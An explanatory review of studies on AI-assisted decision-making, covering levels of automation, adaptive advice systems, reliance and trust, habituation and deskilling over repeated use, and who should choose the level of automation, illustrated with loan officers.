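Meske and Ünal (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Control in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 24 volunteers do a face recognition task at five levels of automation. In both accuracy and speed, each level produced the best results for some people and the worst for others. Each level also had supporters and opponents. Meske and Ünal conclude that no single level suits everyone and that designers should offer several for the same task.

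This may be true, but chance alone could produce the same pattern. If all five levels were equally good for everyone, luck would decide where each person scored highest. The probability that a particular level would be nobody's best would then be (4/5)²⁴, or about 0.5%, so there would be a 98% chance that every level would be the best for at least one person.

The experiment makes it unlikely that one level is far better than the others for nearly everyone. Researchers would have to test each person at every level at least twice to find out whether people really differ in what suits them. For example, if loan officers who did best with immediate advice on Monday usually did best with it on Tuesday too, the difference between officers would be real.

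There is better evidence that people use the same level of control differently. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 142 people could request AI advice on some of their decisions. Those high in need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, requested it 52% of the time, and the others 21% of the time. If a bank gives its officers a button to request advice, one officer may therefore use it on every second file while another works mostly without advice. How much people feel they know about the subject may also matter, as it seemed to for trust in Spillner and colleagues' student task.

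### Estimating who is more likely to be right

A system could choose the level separately for each case. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built an early system of this kind. Participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, including age, occupation and working hours. The AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. The system estimated the participant's chance of being right in four steps:

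1. The participant judges 20 cases without the AI.
2. The system works out a set of if-then rules that would produce similar answers.
3. The participant corrects any rules that don't match their own reasoning.
4. For each new case, the system finds the ten most similar past cases with known answers and checks how often the participant's rules get them right.

Asking people how confident they are would be simpler, but in a small preliminary study, Ma and colleagues found no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy.

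The system gives less weight to past cases that are less similar. Each of the ten cases contributes the following score, and the estimate is the average:

**score = *w* × *correct* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5, where *w* = 2 ÷ (2 + distance)**

Here *correct* is 1 if the rules give the right answer and 0 if they don't, and *distance* measures how much the past case differs from the new one. Suppose all ten cases are at a distance of 0.5, so *w* is 0.8, and the rules get eight of them right. The estimate is 74% rather than 80% because the formula pulls every score towards 50%. If the AI is 77% confident, the system rates it as more likely to be right. Some discount is reasonable because past cases never match the new one exactly, but the system doesn't discount the AI's confidence in the same way, so it may favour the AI when the two scores are close.

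Ma and colleagues tested the method on cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. It identified the right one in 76% of these cases, compared with 67% for a method that used only the AI's confidence. They then compared three ways of using the estimates in an experiment with 289 valid participants:

| Design | If the person is probably better | If the AI is probably better | Final accuracy |
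|---|---|---|---|
| Direct display | Show the recommendation and both estimates | The same | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | Delay the recommendation | Show it immediately | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | Show an explanation but withhold the recommendation | Show both | 75.4% |

People without the AI were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.0% for people who saw its recommendation and confidence and 70% for the AI alone. Only the adaptive workflow did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence, with about one more correct answer per 20 cases. The designs helped mainly when the AI was wrong. One participant said that when the recommendation came first, they "more or less yielded to the AI's judgment".

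When the system judged the person more likely than the AI to be right but the AI's answer was correct, withholding the recommendation led to worse performance than either of the other designs.

People relied on the AI differently across the designs, but their stated trust, perceived autonomy and satisfaction did not differ significantly. No group received delayed advice on every case, so some of the adaptive workflow's benefit may have come from the delay itself rather than from choosing when to use it.

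### Learning which support works

Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard built a system that learned which kind of support to give. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to become more flexible.

The researchers first collected decisions from the 142 people, who received different kinds of support largely at random. For each new decision, the system could then offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both on demand. It chose according to the participant's need for cognition, their score on three initial questions, their record on similar questions, the type of question and whether the AI was right. These inputs can combine in 64 ways, and the system learned the most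 rewarding support for each. The reward was:

**reward = (1 − *λ*) × correct now + *λ* × correct later without help**

With *λ* at 0, the system optimised only the accuracy of the current decision. With *λ* at 1, it optimised only learning, which the researchers measured with questions that participants later answered alone. The researchers tested the system on 316 people and then on 964 others. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from the smaller experiment:

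| Measure and need for cognition | Recommendation and explanation every time | Optimised for accuracy | Optimised for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with support, high | 67%, 69% | 75%, 75% | 66%, 67% |
| Correct with support, low | 65%, 67% | 70%, 77% | 68%, 68% |
| Correct later without support, high | 63%, 63% | 61%, 63% | 61%, 60% |
| Correct later without support, low | 64%, 58% | 56%, 62% | 66%, 62% |
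| Trust from 1 to 5, high | 3.19, 3.26 | 3.76, 3.51 | 3.35, 3.23 |
| Trust from 1 to 5, low | 3.09, 3.11 | 3.51, 3.37 | 3.56, 3.57 |

Optimising for accuracy significantly improved decisions for both groups in both experiments. Varying the kind of support didn't explain the improvement by itself, because people in the larger experiment who received random kinds of support were right only 68% of the time.

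But the system had information that a real one would lack. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, says that the system took into account how confident the AI was. In the experiments, this input was a record of whether the AI's answer was right, a simplification that Buçinca and colleagues call unrealistic. The system often withheld help when this record showed that the AI was wrong. Because there were only two options, it could have recommended the other one and been right every time. The experiments therefore show that choosing the right support can reduce overreliance, but they probably overstate how much a bank would gain from a system that has to estimate when its model is wrong.

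The results for learning were weaker. In the smaller experiment, people low in need for cognition scored 66% on the later questions if the system had optimised for learning and 56% if it had optimised for accuracy. But people who always received recommendations scored 64%, so optimising for accuracy may have harmed learning more than optimising for learning helped it. The larger experiment found no difference.

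Explanations without recommendations had mixed effects on this group in the larger experiment. People who saw only explanations scored 66% on the later questions, compared with 58% for people who also saw recommendations. But when the AI was wrong, they gave more wrong answers (76% compared with 59%), which may be because they thought about the misleading explanation and found it convincing.

In the smaller experiment, trust was significantly higher when the system optimised for accuracy with people high in need for cognition and for learning with the others. In the larger experiment, the kind of support had no significant overall effect on trust, although most of the averages moved in the same direction. Among people low in need for cognition in the smaller experiment, higher trust went with more overreliance (a correlation of 0.44).

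Sorting people into two groups is fairly crude. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes Modiste, a tool that learns a separate policy for each person. The paper uses simulations to identify the kinds of expertise for which this works better than one policy for everyone.

### Different tasks need different support

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested several kinds of support on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the American law school admission test. In the first of three experiments, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in grids of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer but didn't improve after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

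People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. For example, someone who switches half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch 37% of the time at 4 and 25% at 5. The analysis was exploratory, but it may explain why the same delayed advice can correct a hesitant officer and do little for a confident one. Whether the confident officer is right to resist depends on whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

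In the other two experiments, every group with an AI saw the AI's answer immediately, and that answer was right 60% of the time. For the visual puzzles, 100 people worked either without the AI or with its answer, which was shown by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. People with the AI did much better than people without it, but the kind of support made no significant difference.

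For the logic questions, each of 80 people saw the AI's answer either alone or with an explanation or probabilities. Those who saw an AI-written explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for those who saw an expert's explanation, 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 47% for those who saw probabilities. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

Written explanations may help more with logic because people can check each step against the wording of the question. With a visual puzzle, they first have to match the words to shapes. However, the task may not be the only reason for the difference, because Cohen and colleagues used different AI models for the two tasks and each group had only 20 people. Both experiments varied what people saw with the advice, but not when they saw it or whether they could refuse it.

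Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate decisions on the visual puzzles would have been if the system had decided alone whenever one answer was much more probable than the others, and people who could see the probabilities had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when those people decided every puzzle. This suggests that a system might usefully switch between giving advice and deciding autonomously, but nobody in the experiment worked with a system that did so.

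### How repeated use changes trust

People in the larger Harvard experiment typically finished in about 14 minutes, but a loan officer might use the same model for years. Over that time, feedback, visible errors, habit and loss of practice can change how much the officer trusts and relies on it.

Feedback lets officers compare the model's record with their own. Without it, they can judge the model mainly by whether it agrees with them, so a model that shares an officer's mistakes will seem more accurate than one that corrects them.

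Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical and led them to rely on it too little later. The scepticism is partly reasonable, because one error in the first two cases is a much worse record than one in the first fifty.

The level of control may affect whether trust recovers after an early error. An officer who gets immediate advice will keep seeing recommendations and may notice that most are right. An officer who has to request advice may stop asking and never find out that the error was unusual. None of the experiments described here tested this.

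Habit can increase or reduce reliance. Wang and Baiocchi model three possibilities: growing automation bias; alert fatigue, in which people tire of recommendations and ignore even the good ones; and calibrated reliance, in which they gradually learn when the algorithm is reliable.

Officers who have followed the model for a year may have become worse at judging applications alone, but this becomes visible only when they work without the advice. Delayed advice should protect against this better than immediate advice because officers still have to judge every file themselves. According to Wang and Baiocchi, the evidence that AI causes such deskilling is still at an early stage.

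### Why a single session may not predict later behaviour

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects of repeated use by comparing people with different histories on the same day. Suppose a bank measures four groups of loan officers after a year:

| History with the model | Correct decisions today |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Gets it for the first time today | 86% |
| Has had it all year and still has it | 82% |
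| Had it all year but lost it today | 77% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain from first use, 86 − 80 = 6 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the change from having used the model before, 82 − 86 = −4 points. Together they give the model's total effect after a year, a gain of only 2 points. The *skilling effect* is the difference between officers who have just lost the model and officers who never had it, 77 − 80 = −3 points. A single-session experiment would mostly measure the 6-point gain and could miss both the decline and the loss of skill. Conversely, a model that confuses people on the first day may help them once they have learned to use it.

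Long experiments can also mislead if only a random subset of cases comes with advice. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of automation bias, people agree with the AI more after seeing more of its recent recommendations. Suppose officers would agree with the model 80% of the time when they first see its advice, and 95% once they are used to seeing it on every file. If the bank tests the model by showing advice on a random half of the files, officers see only half as much advice as they would in normal use. Agreement on the advised files would settle at about 87.5% rather than 95%, so the bank would underestimate how often officers will agree with the model when it advises them on every file.

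Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose a trial in which some people always have the algorithm, some never have it, some start at different times and others stop at different times. This design would measure all four effects but would need more participants than a simple comparison. Their paper contains no new experiment with people, so it doesn't show how large these effects are in practice.

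### Who chooses the level

An alternative to an adaptive system is to let users choose the level of automation. IF's *Understanding and influencing decisions*, part of a catalogue of design patterns, shows a settings box with the options "fully automated", "suggesting" and "off". It suggests that designers start with little automation and increase it as people become familiar with the product. This is design advice and doesn't show whether people choose well.

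Users have information that the system lacks, such as how tired they are or whether they want to practise. But overconfident officers may turn off the advice they most need or, if they have to request it, never ask.

A system that chooses how much control the officer has can avoid some of these mistakes, but it takes that choice away from the officer. An officer who never sees the model's recommendation on a difficult file can't decide whether it would have been useful. If the officer then makes a mistake that the model would have prevented, it is unclear whether the officer, the designer or the bank should take the blame.

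The system also needs a goal, and the bank and its officers may want different ones. The bank may care most about limiting this year's defaults, while an officer early in their career may want to learn. In the Harvard system, the value of *λ* settles this conflict. In a later version of their paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should set the goal themselves rather than have managers impose it. They also warn that employers could use estimates of skill or motivation to discriminate against workers, and want users to decide what the system may record about them.

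Ma and colleagues' results suggest that direct display could be a compromise. People always saw the recommendation and both estimates, and decided for themselves how to use them. About a quarter said they ignored the estimates. People with direct display were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% when the system chose when to show advice. A bank might accept about one more wrong decision in a hundred so that its officers always see all of this information.
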